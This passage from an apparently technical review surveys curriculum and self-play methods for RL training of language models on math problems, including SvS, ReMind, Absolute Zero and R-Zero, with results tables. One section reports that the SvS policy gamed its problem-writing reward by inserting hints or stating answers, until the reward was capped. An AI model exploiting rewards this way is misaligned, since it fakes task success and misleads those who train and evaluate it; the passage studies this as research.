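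Their explanation is that steps shared by right and wrong solutions receive advantages of both signs, which cancel, so the update mainly affects the steps that differ. When solutions share few steps, the update raises or lowers the probability of whole solutions at once. After the team removed the low-overlap problems and trained for about 200 more steps, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 91.8% on AIME 2025 and from 85.6% to 89.5% on AIME 2026. Comparing this with a run that removed the same number of problems at random would show how much of the gain came from the choice of problems.

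### Adding problems where the policy fails

Removing problems without replacing them shrinks the set and repeats the remaining ones more often, so a long run also needs new problems. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used new problems to target a policy's failures. They first trained the policy on MATH-12k and logged its success rate on every problem at each pass. They counted a problem as a weakness if its success rate never reached 50% and tended to fall over time.

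LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted the concepts behind these problems, such as distances in three dimensions, and combined concepts from the same topic into new problems. It wrote more new problems for topics with more failures. A separate reasoning model then attempted each new problem several times, and the problem was kept only if at least half of the answers agreed.

Finally, the policy attempted the new problems, and the researchers kept those of middling difficulty, for instance those it solved 25% to 75% of the time. This check also catches some faulty problems. In one synthetic problem, D was the midpoint of BC, yet BD was 3 longer than DC. The policy never produced the stored answer, 15/2.

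*SwS* added 40,000 problems this way and removed none. The baseline trained on the original set for the same number of steps, so it used each original problem about four times as often. Across eight benchmarks, the new problems raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 56.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 60.7% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, which started from a different set of 17,500 problems. These averages use one attempt per AIME problem; with the paper's 32-attempt AIME averages, the gains shrink to 8.3 and 4.3 points.

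To separate the effect of targeting from that of dataset size, Liang and colleagues added 40,000 existing problems from the Big-Math collection, chosen either at random or for their similarity to problems the policy had failed. The targeted problems gave higher accuracy. The policy soon solved the random ones in every rollout, after which they no longer contributed to training. Similarly, the easy synthetic problems helped most at first but their benefit levelled off, while the hardest ones kept improving accuracy for longest.

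Much of the benefit may depend on the outside models. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote, checked and answered its own problems, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and its average accuracy over 32 attempts on AIME 2025 fell from 22.3% to 17.8%. These results all measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether targeted problems widen the range of problems a policy can solve.

*SwS* changes the problem set once, whereas *Question Begets Question* (2026) changes it regularly. Each round selects 300 variants of seed problems, preferring those that the policy solves in about half of its attempts, where rewards vary most. The policy trains on them for one pass, in at most 150 steps, before the next selection. Every seed with a usable variant gets one place first, and a cap limits its total, so a few seeds with many usable variants can't fill the set.

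Choosing problems the model solves about half the time gives GRPO a strong signal, but Bayesian Boundary Gating would skip these problems because more practice on them adds almost nothing to Pass@16. The best selection therefore depends on whether the aim is to solve problems more reliably or to solve a wider range of problems. *Actor-Curator* (2026) replaces fixed difficulty rules with a second trained component that chooses problems by how much they improve the policy. It estimates this improvement by comparing the policy before and after each update.

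### Bringing old problems back

After a problem leaves the problem set, updates on other problems can still make the policy worse at solving it. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied this in a vision-language model trained on about 123,000 problems. They rechecked problems that the model had once solved in every rollout and found at least one wrong answer in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%).

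That figure overstates forgetting, because even a constant 97% success rate on these problems would produce an error in about 22% of groups of eight by chance. Qin and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint, they returned the same mastered problems to training either at once or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the delayed group fell behind in the share of problems solved in all 16 attempts.

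Their remedy, ReMind, places a quarter of newly mastered problems in a queue. Every fifth step, queued problems replace up to a tenth of the batch. A problem leaves the queue if all its new rollouts are right and otherwise goes to the back. Reviews take up only about 2% of training, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks was:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.3 |
| GRPO, reviewing random mastered problems | 62.4 |
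| GRPO, reviewing random earlier problems | 62.9 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.1 |
| DAPO | 61.0 |
| DAPO with ReMind | 64.5 |

Random reviews account for about 70% of ReMind's gain over GRPO, so reviewing old problems matters more than choosing them carefully. Increasing reviews to 10% of training lowered accuracy to 62.8%. Three more ReMind runs all scored about 64.2%, but the GRPO figure comes from a single run.

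Reviews also helped the model retain its ability to solve problems it could solve before training. Qin and colleagues tested this on 292 validation problems that the base model solved at least once, but in no more than half of 64 attempts. After GRPO, the model could no longer solve 11.0% of them, compared with 6.8% after ReMind.

Entropy under ReMind recovered from an early drop and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8, while under GRPO it declined. ReMind reviewed problems too rarely for the entropy on those problems to explain the difference. This complicates the case for always training on new problems, because entropy was higher when a few familiar problems were mixed into the model's first pass over a large set. A full second pass with GRPO did not have the same benefit, ending with a validation accuracy of 49.7%, compared with 53.9% after one pass with ReMind.

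ReMind samples new solutions each time it reviews a problem. Replaying stored solutions gives less consistent results. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), adding old successful solutions to GRPO training raised accuracy by 10.6 points in one setting and lowered it by 3.4 points in another.

The same reasoning applies to problems that are still too hard. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) proposes keeping solved and unsolved problems in separate pools and occasionally retesting them, starting with those that have gone untested longest. A solved problem can then return to training if the policy starts to fail it, and an unsolved one can return once the policy first answers it correctly.

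## Variants written by the model from its own solutions

Changing the training set during a run requires a steady supply of new problems with reliable answers. *SwS* took its problems from a 70-billion-parameter model and gained little when a smaller model had to write and answer them alone. In SvS, a later method from much the same group, the policy writes new problems from its own correct solutions, without any outside model. Each new problem keeps the answer of the original. The method grew out of the trial swap of problems at step 300, and Liang and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026.

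### One training step

Each step begins like ordinary RLVR. The program draws 256 problems from the training set, samples eight solutions to each and compares the final answers with the answer key. Each group of eight that contains both right and wrong solutions goes into a buffer for the next update.

SvS then selects the problems that the policy finds hard but not impossible, those with one to four correct solutions out of eight. (The published pseudocode uses strict inequalities, which would leave only two or three, but the text includes the endpoints.) The policy writes eight new problems from each correct solution. The prompt contains the solution but not the original problem, along with an instruction to write a problem that would "most plausibly elicit such a response".

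The policy makes eight attempts at every new problem, and the program compares the results with the original problem's answer. The buffer ends up with three kinds of training data, and in each kind GRPO compares outputs that share an input:

| Task | Input | Output | Condition for a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving an original problem | the problem | a solution | the final answer matches the key |
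| Writing a new problem | a correct solution | a problem | 1 to 5 of 8 attempts reach the original answer |
| Solving a new problem | the new problem | a solution | the final answer matches the original key |

The program empties the buffer after the update, so each new problem lasts for only one step. When the original problem comes up again, the policy writes new variants.

In one published example, a quadratic polynomial p satisfies p(1) = 1, p(2) = 3 and p(3) = 2. The task is to find m + n, where m/n is the only non-integer among the four real solutions of p(p(x)) = x. The polynomial is −(3/2)x² + (13/2)x − 4. Solving p(x) = x gives 1 and 8/3, and the other two solutions are 2 and 3, which p swaps. The answer is 8 + 3 = 11.

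The eight variants that the policy wrote from one correct solution all keep this polynomial, and seven keep the equation. The other uses p(x) = x instead and wrongly gives the number of solutions as four, but its non-integer solution is still 8/3. Most include an instruction to find the polynomial first and then the roots, and two omit that three of the four solutions are integers. The policy reached 11 in three to seven of its eight attempts at each variant, and in 44 of 64 attempts overall (69%). Its success rate on the original was at most 50%, or SvS would not have selected the problem. Some of that difference is luck, since the selection favours problems on which the policy happened to do badly, but spelling out the first step also makes a problem easier.

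The variants therefore work partly like the hints in *QuestA*, except that the policy writes them from its own correct solutions and needs no worked solution from a stronger model. They also make more use of rare successes. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a correct solution in about a third of cases. Ordinary RLVR reinforces that solution once, whereas SvS also has the policy use it to write eight related problems and make 64 further attempts. But a problem with no correct solution in the group gets no variants, so SvS cannot help where the policy fails completely.

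It is less clear that variants lead the policy to new solution methods. MasterVito (2025) suggests in *SvS*, the project's public code repository, that variants can differ greatly in structure and so draw out new lines of reasoning. But the polynomial variants differ mainly in wording and in how much they reveal. Prompting the policy for problems that fit the solution it has just found may even discourage new methods. Common methods also produce more correct solutions than rare ones, and so more variants. Counting distinct correct solutions, as d'Aliberti and colleagues did on ModeBench, would show whether SvS preserves the rare methods.

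### A reward that the policy learned to exploit

SvS needs no new answer key because the policy writes each new problem to fit a solution whose answer is already known. If a solution ending in 11 correctly solves the new problem, then 11 is the new problem's answer. But the policy may write a problem that the solution does not fit, so SvS tests the fit indirectly, by checking whether attempts at the new problem reach the original answer.

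In the first version of the reward, a variant needed only one matching attempt out of eight. The policy learned to exploit this by putting hints in the problem or stating the answer. A variant of the polynomial problem could, for instance, mention that the non-integer solution is 8/3 and ask for m + n. Every attempt would then succeed without finding the polynomial, and the policy would still earn the reward for writing the variant. Liang and colleagues fixed this by adding an upper limit, so that a variant earns the reward only if between one and five attempts match.

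The effect of the limit follows from the binomial distribution. If each attempt reaches the stored answer with probability p, the first reward pays out with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which keeps rising with p. The final reward pays out with probability

Σ C(8, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁸⁻ʲ, summed over j = 1 to 5

| Chance that one attempt matches | First reward pays out | Final reward pays out |
|---|---|---|
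| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 35% | 97% | 94% |
| 50% | over 99% | 85% |
| 75% | over 99% | 32% |
| 95% | over 99% | 1% |

The policy now gets the most reward for writing variants that it solves about 35% of the time. A variant that gives away the answer gets no reward, but one with a partial hint is still rewarded if the hint brings a nearly impossible problem into the middle range of solve rates.

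In the polynomial example, the variants with three, four and five matches each earned a reward of 1, and the other five, with six or seven matches, earned 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. If all eight variants from a solution earn the same reward, the group has no effect on how the policy writes, as with a group of ordinary solutions that all earn the same reward.

The upper limit applies only to the reward for writing variants. When training the model to solve problems, SvS keeps every variant with between one and seven matches, so all eight polynomial variants were used in the update. Bayesian Boundary Gating, which skips problems with four or more correct rollouts out of eight, would have kept only one of them.

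### Faulty variants that pass the check

A variant can pass this check and still be a bad problem. One of the three rewarded polynomial variants asks for m + n without defining m and n, so the solver has to guess that m/n is the non-integer solution in lowest terms. Half of the attempts still reached the correct answer, 11. In one failed attempt, the solver made a factorising mistake, got complex roots, used the real part of one, 13/6, as m/n, and answered 19. The vague wording and the algebra mistake may both have contributed to this wrong answer, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

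A variant whose true answer differs from the stored one is a more serious problem. Suppose the policy solves such a variant correctly 80% of the time and reaches the stored answer by mistake the other 20%. The model then receives the writing reward 83% of the time, compared with 32% for a sound variant that the policy solves 75% of the time. The number of matches alone cannot distinguish a wrong stored answer from a difficult problem. As with faulty rewordings, training the policy to solve the variant then reinforces the mistaken attempts and penalises the correct ones.

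SvS ignores useful information in the answers that do not match the stored one. If they are scattered, the problem is probably hard, but if most of them agree on one other value, the stored answer is probably wrong. *SwS* used this kind of agreement to screen its synthetic problems, and SvS could apply the same test to the attempts it already has, without further sampling.

The solutions that variants start from are also less certain to be correct than the prompt implies, because the program has checked only their final answers. The solution behind the polynomial variants calculates that p(p(3)) = 3, then concludes in the same line that p(p(3)) ≠ 3. It still reaches 11 because it had already found 8/3 by another method. A solution with a flaw like this can produce a sound problem, as it did here, but it gives the policy a less reliable description of what the new problem should require.

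Liang and colleagues do not report how many variants have a wrong stored answer. The benchmark results suggest that these errors were too rare to ruin training. To find out how much they harmed it, someone would have to solve a sample of variants independently, including those that earned the writing reward.

### Results on competition problems

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on DAPO-Math-17K (DAPO-17k for short) for 600 steps. The baseline was a reasonably strong version of RLVR. It used GRPO with Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling, as SvS did, and its average Pass@32 of 44.6% was slightly higher than that of two other openly released 32-billion-parameter models, SimpleRL-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All scores are in per cent, and OlymMATH is a set of olympiad problems with an easy and a hard part:

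| Benchmark | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, RLVR | Pass@1, SvS | Pass@32, before | Pass@32, RLVR | Pass@32, SvS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.0 | 30.0 | 40.5 | 34.6 | 42.4 | 65.2 |
| BeyondAIME | 7.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 35.9 | 45.9 |
| Math24o | 26.0 | 39.6 | 44.1 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| OlymMATH, easy | 8.6 | 17.9 | 21.8 | 35.2 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
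| OlymMATH, hard | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| Average | 11.2 | 22.5 | 27.9 | 35.2 | 44.6 | 53.1 |

SvS raised average Pass@1 by 5.4 points and average Pass@32 by 8.5 points, whereas many remedies for entropy collapse improve one at the expense of the other. However, Pass@32 fell on both parts of OlymMATH, and Pass@1 fell on the hard part.

The two AIME contests account for four-fifths of the average gain in Pass@32. They have few problems, so their scores are noisy, and Liang and colleagues also used them to choose each run's checkpoint, which tends to inflate every run's AIME scores. On the other four benchmarks, SvS leads by an average of 2.5 points in Pass@32 and 2.9 in Pass@1. These gains are meaningful if they hold up, but they are much smaller than the Pass@32 gains of 18.3 and 22.8 points on the AIME contests.

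A second pair of runs provides stronger evidence. After 300 steps of training on MATH-12k, average Pass@32 was 38.6% for RLVR and 54.6% for SvS, while Pass@1 was 16.6% and 22.0%. This time the gain in Pass@32 does not depend on AIME, since SvS scored an average of 15.3 points higher than RLVR on the other four benchmarks. Both parts of OlymMATH improved, from 36.2% to 63.6% and from 16.4% to 24.8%. SvS reached a slightly higher average Pass@32 when trained on these easier problems than when trained on DAPO-17k, in half as many steps.

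On a wider set of mathematics benchmarks, SvS improved on RLVR by about as much for smaller models as for the large one. After training on MATH-12k, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had an average Pass@1 on six benchmarks of 54.8% with RLVR and 57.7% with SvS. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 49.4% with RLVR and 51.8% with SvS. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 54.8% and 57.3% on those six benchmarks and three harder ones. Nearly half of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain came from OlympiadBench, where it scored 30.2% with RLVR and 38.4% with SvS. These comparisons cover only Pass@1, so they don't show whether SvS also widens the range of problems that small models can solve.

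When the method is applied to code, the policy writes a task description from a correct program. Liang and colleagues also report gains on code, after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without adjusting any hyperparameters. If a new task keeps the original unit tests, as a mathematical variant keeps the original answer, the check should be more reliable than in mathematics, because a program for a different task will rarely pass every test by accident.

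### The cost of integer answers

Every answer in DAPO-17k is an integer. SvS can vary the problems, but by design it cannot vary the answers, so each variant adds another integer to the training data. On benchmarks with other kinds of answers, the result was worse than no training at all. The table gives Pass@1 in per cent, and the last column shows a run that added 8,000 problems with open-ended answers from the DeepMath collection:

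| Benchmark | Before training | RLVR, DAPO-17k | SvS, DAPO-17k | SvS, 8,000 problems added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 |
| MATH-500 | 82.6 | 87.0 | 75.6 | 88.6 |
| Minerva | 43.0 | 45.6 | 42.3 | 47.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 49.2 | 54.8 | 45.9 | 59.9 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 79.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
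| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| BeyondAIME | 7.0 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| Average | 49.0 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 62.8 |

On MATH-500, SvS scored 11.4 points below RLVR and 7.0 below the untrained model. It also scored below the untrained model on Minerva, OlympiadBench and the Gaokao problems, which come from China's university entrance exam. Its average across all nine benchmarks was slightly lower than RLVR's, despite its 20-point lead on AIME 2024.

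Liang and colleagues blame the answer format both here and for the losses on OlymMATH, and three observations support this explanation. The losses are concentrated on benchmarks where many answers are not integers. OlymMATH scores rose sharply when SvS trained on MATH-12k, whose answers are more varied. Training on the open-ended problems reversed the losses, raising MATH-500 to 88.6% while lowering scores on the AIME-style benchmarks by only a few points.

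RLVR trained on the same integer-only problems without any such loss, so the format of the training set cannot fully explain it. SvS appears to amplify the format's effect. A problem with four right solutions produces 32 variants, and up to 256 attempts at them enter the update with the same integer as the only rewarded answer. Besides learning to expect integers, a policy could learn to recognise the polynomial with values 1, 3 and 2 and answer 11 without solving anything. It has the opportunity because it visits each DAPO-17k problem about nine times in 600 steps. The gains on unseen competition problems show that the policy learned more than this, but the variants keep the original problem's answer, which weakens the claim that fresh variants prevent memorisation.

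The repaired run's average of 62.8% is 4.2 points above RLVR on DAPO-17k, but it had 8,000 more training problems, which might have helped RLVR too. An RLVR run on the same 25,000 problems would show how much of the difference comes from SvS.

### Extra training, hard problems and new problems

SvS gives the policy more training data per step than RLVR and takes much of it from hard problems, so the new problems may not account for all of the gain. Liang and colleagues tested this with three further runs on DAPO-17k. The first extended ordinary RLVR until the policy had trained on as many problem-solution pairs as under SvS. The second matched SvS's amount of data at each step by sampling more solutions to the original hard problems. The third used the full SvS procedure but with variants of easier problems, those with three to six correct solutions out of eight.

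The table separates the AIME contests, which determined the choice of checkpoints, from the four other competition benchmarks (averages in per cent):

| Training | Pass@1, all six | Pass@1, AIME | Pass@1, other four | Pass@32, all six | Pass@32, AIME | Pass@32, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 22.5 | 29.4 | 19.1 | 44.6 | 47.5 | 43.1 |
| Longer RLVR | 24.6 | 31.5 | 21.2 | 46.3 | 52.5 | 43.2 |
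| Extra rollouts on hard problems | 21.7 | 27.8 | 18.7 | 50.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 |
| SvS on easier problems | 22.8 | 29.5 | 19.4 | 42.8 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| SvS | 27.9 | 39.9 | 22.0 | 53.1 | 68.0 | 45.6 |

Extra rollouts on old hard problems account for 6.3 of the 8.5 points gained in Pass@32, though they leave Pass@1 slightly below the RLVR baseline. Longer training accounts for little of the gain. Liang and colleagues point out that hard problems add many wrong solutions to the update. Penalising these wrong solutions keeps the policy exploring, as in the experiments that trained only on negative advantages, but does less to make its right answers reliable.

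Variants of easier problems had no such benefit. Average Pass@32 was 1.8 points lower than with plain RLVR, even though the policy faced new problems at every step. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that new problems alone do not preserve the range of problems a policy can solve. It agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that more practice on problems the policy already solves mostly sharpens the policy.

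Outside AIME, the evidence that new problems help is surprisingly weak. Extra rollouts reached a higher Pass@32 than SvS on the other four benchmarks taken together, and longer RLVR came within a point of SvS in Pass@1. But the answer format distorts this comparison, because SvS lost to extra rollouts in Pass@32 only on OlymMATH. On BeyondAIME, which wasn't used to choose checkpoints, SvS led by 45.9% to 40.7% in Pass@32 and by 19.2% to 13.9% in Pass@1. Repeating the same ablations on MATH-12k, where SvS also gained on OlymMATH, would avoid this distortion.

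Even where SvS clearly beats extra rollouts, the reason is uncertain. Liang and colleagues conclude that a changing set of problems matters, but the two runs also differ in other ways. Variants can be easier than their originals because they contain steps from a correct solution, and only SvS trains the policy to write problems. An additional run could test this by storing the first variants of each problem and reusing them on later passes. If it did as well as SvS, the benefit would come from the extra wording or the hints, and the problems would not need to be renewed continually.

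### What practice in writing problems contributes

Liang and colleagues tested the writing task separately by keeping only 20% of the writing examples in each update. This run did about as well as full SvS on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, where the answers are integers, but significantly worse on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They conclude that writing problems keeps the policy from overfitting to the training set.

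That fits an explanation based on answer format, since a written problem does not end in an integer and so weakens the habit of producing one. But the protection was far from complete, because full SvS on DAPO-17k, with all of its writing examples, still fell to 75.6% on MATH-500. The writing task seems to reduce damage that SvS causes by training so heavily on inherited answers. Using a more varied set of answers removes the cause more directly. The test used only the integer-only set, so it is not known whether the writing task still helps once the answers are varied.

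Training had little effect on general abilities. Across nine benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and code, the untrained model averaged 73.4%, compared with 73.0% after RLVR on DAPO-17k and 73.8% after SvS. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, RLVR lowered the score from 56.1% to 53.7%, while SvS left it unchanged. The drop on MATH-500 is therefore unlikely to reflect a general decline in the model.

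### Entropy and performance over many attempts

Liang and colleagues plotted entropy for LLaMA-3.1-8B trained on MATH-12k and for Qwen2.5-32B trained on MATH-12k and on DAPO-17k. In all three settings, entropy fell steadily under RLVR with Clip-Higher and stayed within a fairly narrow range under SvS. In the 600-step runs on DAPO-17k, performance on the AIME benchmarks stopped improving after about 450 steps with RLVR but continued to improve with SvS.

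The SvS paper attributes the stable entropy to new problems, which keep the policy from reusing memorised solutions. But harder problems and a different mix of training text can also raise measured entropy, and SvS changes both. Writing problem variants allows far more freedom than calculating an answer. Entropy on a fixed set of test problems would therefore be more informative.

On MATH-12k, SvS also lengthened the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models' responses to training problems, while RLVR never did. In one published AIME problem, nine baseball players each choose chocolate, vanilla or strawberry ice cream, with more choosing chocolate than vanilla, more choosing vanilla than strawberry, and at least one choosing each flavour. The RLVR model counted a split of five, two and two as valid, although vanilla and strawberry are then tied, and got 2,772 assignments. The SvS model checked each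 case at length and found the correct total, 2,016. This pair of responses illustrates the change in style but is little evidence of how often the extra checking helps.

To see whether SvS expands what the model can solve, Liang and colleagues raised the number of attempts to 256 on the AIME contests and 1,024 on BeyondAIME and MATH-500, and allowed responses of up to 24,000 tokens, three times the usual limit. On the AIME contests, both trained models outperformed the untrained one at every number of attempts, and SvS was well ahead of RLVR. On MATH-500, only RLVR showed the reversal that Yue and colleagues had described, while SvS remained ahead of both other models at high numbers of attempts.

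A problem-by-problem comparison, with 1,024 responses per problem, found AIME problems that RLVR rarely solved but SvS solved up to 80% of the time. In both contests, there was one problem that RLVR failed in every attempt and SvS solved. This shows that SvS retains or gains abilities that RLVR lacks. Showing that these abilities are new would also require evidence that the untrained model cannot solve those problems.

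The sampling method may exaggerate the lead of SvS over RLVR in Pass@k. All evaluations used top-p sampling at 0.7, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. If the top token has a probability of 0.7 or more, it is always chosen. A policy with low entropy therefore produces nearly the same response each time, even if it could still find alternatives when sampling from the full distribution. The setting also limits the variety of the untrained model's responses. Sampling from the full distribution would give a fairer measure of the solutions each model has kept.

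### Computing cost

SvS needs no outside models or new answer keys, but it uses many more samples than ordinary RLVR, which samples eight solutions per problem. For a hard problem with one correct solution, SvS generates 80 samples: the eight original solutions, eight new problems and 64 attempts at those problems. With four correct solutions, the total rises to 296 (8 + 32 + 256).

The compute SvS needs depends on how many problems fall in the hard range. If a fifth of a batch of 256 does, with an average of 2.5 correct solutions each, a step needs about 11,300 samples, five and a half times the 2,048 for RLVR. This ratio changes during training because easy problems and problems without a correct solution need no extra samples. SvS also lengthens the responses, which adds to the compute.

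The longer RLVR run compensates for part of this difference, but it matches the number of training pairs, not computing time. Variants that the policy always or never solves use eight attempts each and contribute nothing to its practice in solving. Ordinary RLVR with dynamic sampling also discards groups, so it is hard to say which method the comparison favours. Measuring accuracy against GPU hours would settle this. It would also show whether extra rollouts on hard problems, which need no writing stage, improve Pass@32 more for the same GPU time.

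Other groups can run these comparisons. MasterVito released the training and evaluation code in August 2025, followed in December by the training data, three SvS models of different sizes, and a 7-billion-parameter model for code.

### Later methods with other ways of checking

SvS needs both an answer key and at least one correct solution. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) starts with the problems SvS has to leave out, those the policy has not solved in any earlier round. For each, a model called the conjecturer writes a related but simpler problem, and a solver attempts both. The problems are written in the proof language Lean, so its compiler can check every solution directly. No problem takes its answer from another, which rules out the wrong answer keys that can slip through in SvS.

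*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) focuses on a single target problem. A proposer writes practice problems related to the target, guided by a sample of its earlier problems and how often the solver succeeded on them. The rewards come from running code. The proposer and the solver share a frozen Qwen3-8B model, but each has its own small set of trainable weights, so learning to write problems cannot directly change the solver. In SvS, the same weights learn both tasks, which is why the writing task can affect overfitting.

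*TTVS* (2026) is the method most similar to SvS, and also has the model produce equivalent versions of problems during training. It uses unlabelled test questions and combines a reward for accuracy with one for consistency across the versions. Without an answer key, the model's answers can be consistent across versions and still be wrong. *TTVS* reports better performance across eight model architectures, and better results than reinforcement learning on large labelled sets. However, *TTVS* trains on the questions it is later tested on, though without their answers, while SvS has to generalize to new problems.

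## Newly invented problems and problem generators

SvS only varies existing problems, so each new problem keeps the original's answer. A problem invented from scratch needs an answer from another source. Researchers have obtained answers by running code, by taking a vote among the model's own attempts, and by writing programs that produce each problem together with a way to check its answer.

### Coding tasks with computed answers

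*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model both to write tasks, as the proposer, and to attempt them, as the solver. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, so that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 20. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the list and must predict 20. In an abduction task, it sees the program and 20 and must find a list that gives that output, and [2, 4] is as acceptable as the original. In an induction task, it sees several inputs and outputs with a short description and must write the program, which Python then tests on hidden examples.

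For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different, then produces a program and an input. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if both runs finish without an error and give the same output, which becomes the answer key. Valid tasks go to the solver and into a store of examples for later prompts. The process starts from one program that returns its input unchanged.

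The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

This seems to favour the hardest tasks, but a very hard task often has no successful attempt and so earns nothing. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at 0.65 when the success rate p is about 26%, below the 35% that earns the highest reward in SvS. A task that reveals its own answer gets no reward, because every attempt succeeds.

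Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion one gained 13.2. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 50.4% beats the previous best model of the same size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 curated problems. However, Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at code, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8% from that model. With Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier recipe based on curated problems also did slightly better, at 20.5% compared with 19.2%. The model's own tasks therefore worked almost as well as human ones. All these scores use only the model's most likely answer to each problem, so they don't measure how wide a range of problems it can solve.

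### Answers by majority vote

Most mathematics problems don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's most common answer instead. They make two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that attempts them, and train the copies in turn. While the Challenger trains, the Solver stays frozen and answers each new problem ten times. If a share p of its answers agrees with the most common one, the Challenger earns

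1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when the most common answer accounts for half of the attempts. After five training steps, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on them for 15 steps with GRPO, using the majority answers as the key.

The two reward rules differ because Absolute Zero checks answers with Python, which is exact, so a low success rate means that a task is hard. In R-Zero, low agreement can also mean that the problem is ambiguous or that the majority is wrong, so R-Zero reduces the reward when agreement is low. But a question with two possible readings can still split the Solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward.

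The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds, in per cent. The untrained Challenger writes problems without having had any training in how to do so:

| Starting model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
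| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 36.6 |

R-Zero scored higher than Absolute Zero with all four models even though the answers it trains on are less reliable, perhaps because it trains on mathematics while Absolute Zero trains on code. Problems from the untrained Challenger produced about two thirds of the gain with Qwen3-8B-Base and a third or less with the other models.

Continuing for more rounds eventually made the Solver worse. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Huang and colleagues compared the usual pair of models with a single model that played both roles. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics and the share of majority answers that were right, both in per cent:

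| Round | Accuracy, two models | Right answers in key, two models | Accuracy, one model | Right answers in key, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

The first round raised accuracy by 5.5 points, the next two together added one point, and the fourth lowered it by 2.6. By the third round, Gemini, which served as the judge, marked more than half of the answers in the key wrong. GPT-4o marked a larger share correct in a smaller sample (79%, 69% and 63% over the first three rounds), but the decline was similar.

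The answer key probably became less accurate because the problems became harder. When Huang and colleagues tested the Solver from the first round on 200 problems from each of the three rounds, it scored 59%, 53% and 47%. The trend is less clear for the base model, which scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the same problems.

Wrong answers in the key can't fully explain the eventual decline, though. Solvers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters had similarly accurate keys in each round, but the smallest began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its key was right, while the largest kept improving until the third, when only 48.8% was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on self-generated data may also reduce diversity or amplify a model's biases. Their benchmark scores can't confirm this because they measure average accuracy.

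In theory, majority voting should reduce entropy. In the three-route example where the most likely route is wrong, one step with a true answer key raised entropy from 0.90 to 0.96. A majority vote marks that route as right, so the same step instead lowers entropy to 0.80. Majority voting therefore removes one of the main reasons hard problems help preserve entropy.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes the gate that controls which generated problems enter training from the reward for solving them. Absolute Zero checks both independently by running code. R-Zero bases both on a vote among the Solver's answers, so the same mistake can let a faulty problem into training and then reward a wrong answer to it.

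### Entropy and Pass@k under self-play

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) directly measured entropy and Pass@k when Absolute Zero was used to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder models. Entropy collapsed in both, even though the proposer kept writing new tasks and made them harder as training went on. New problems are therefore not enough to prevent entropy collapse.

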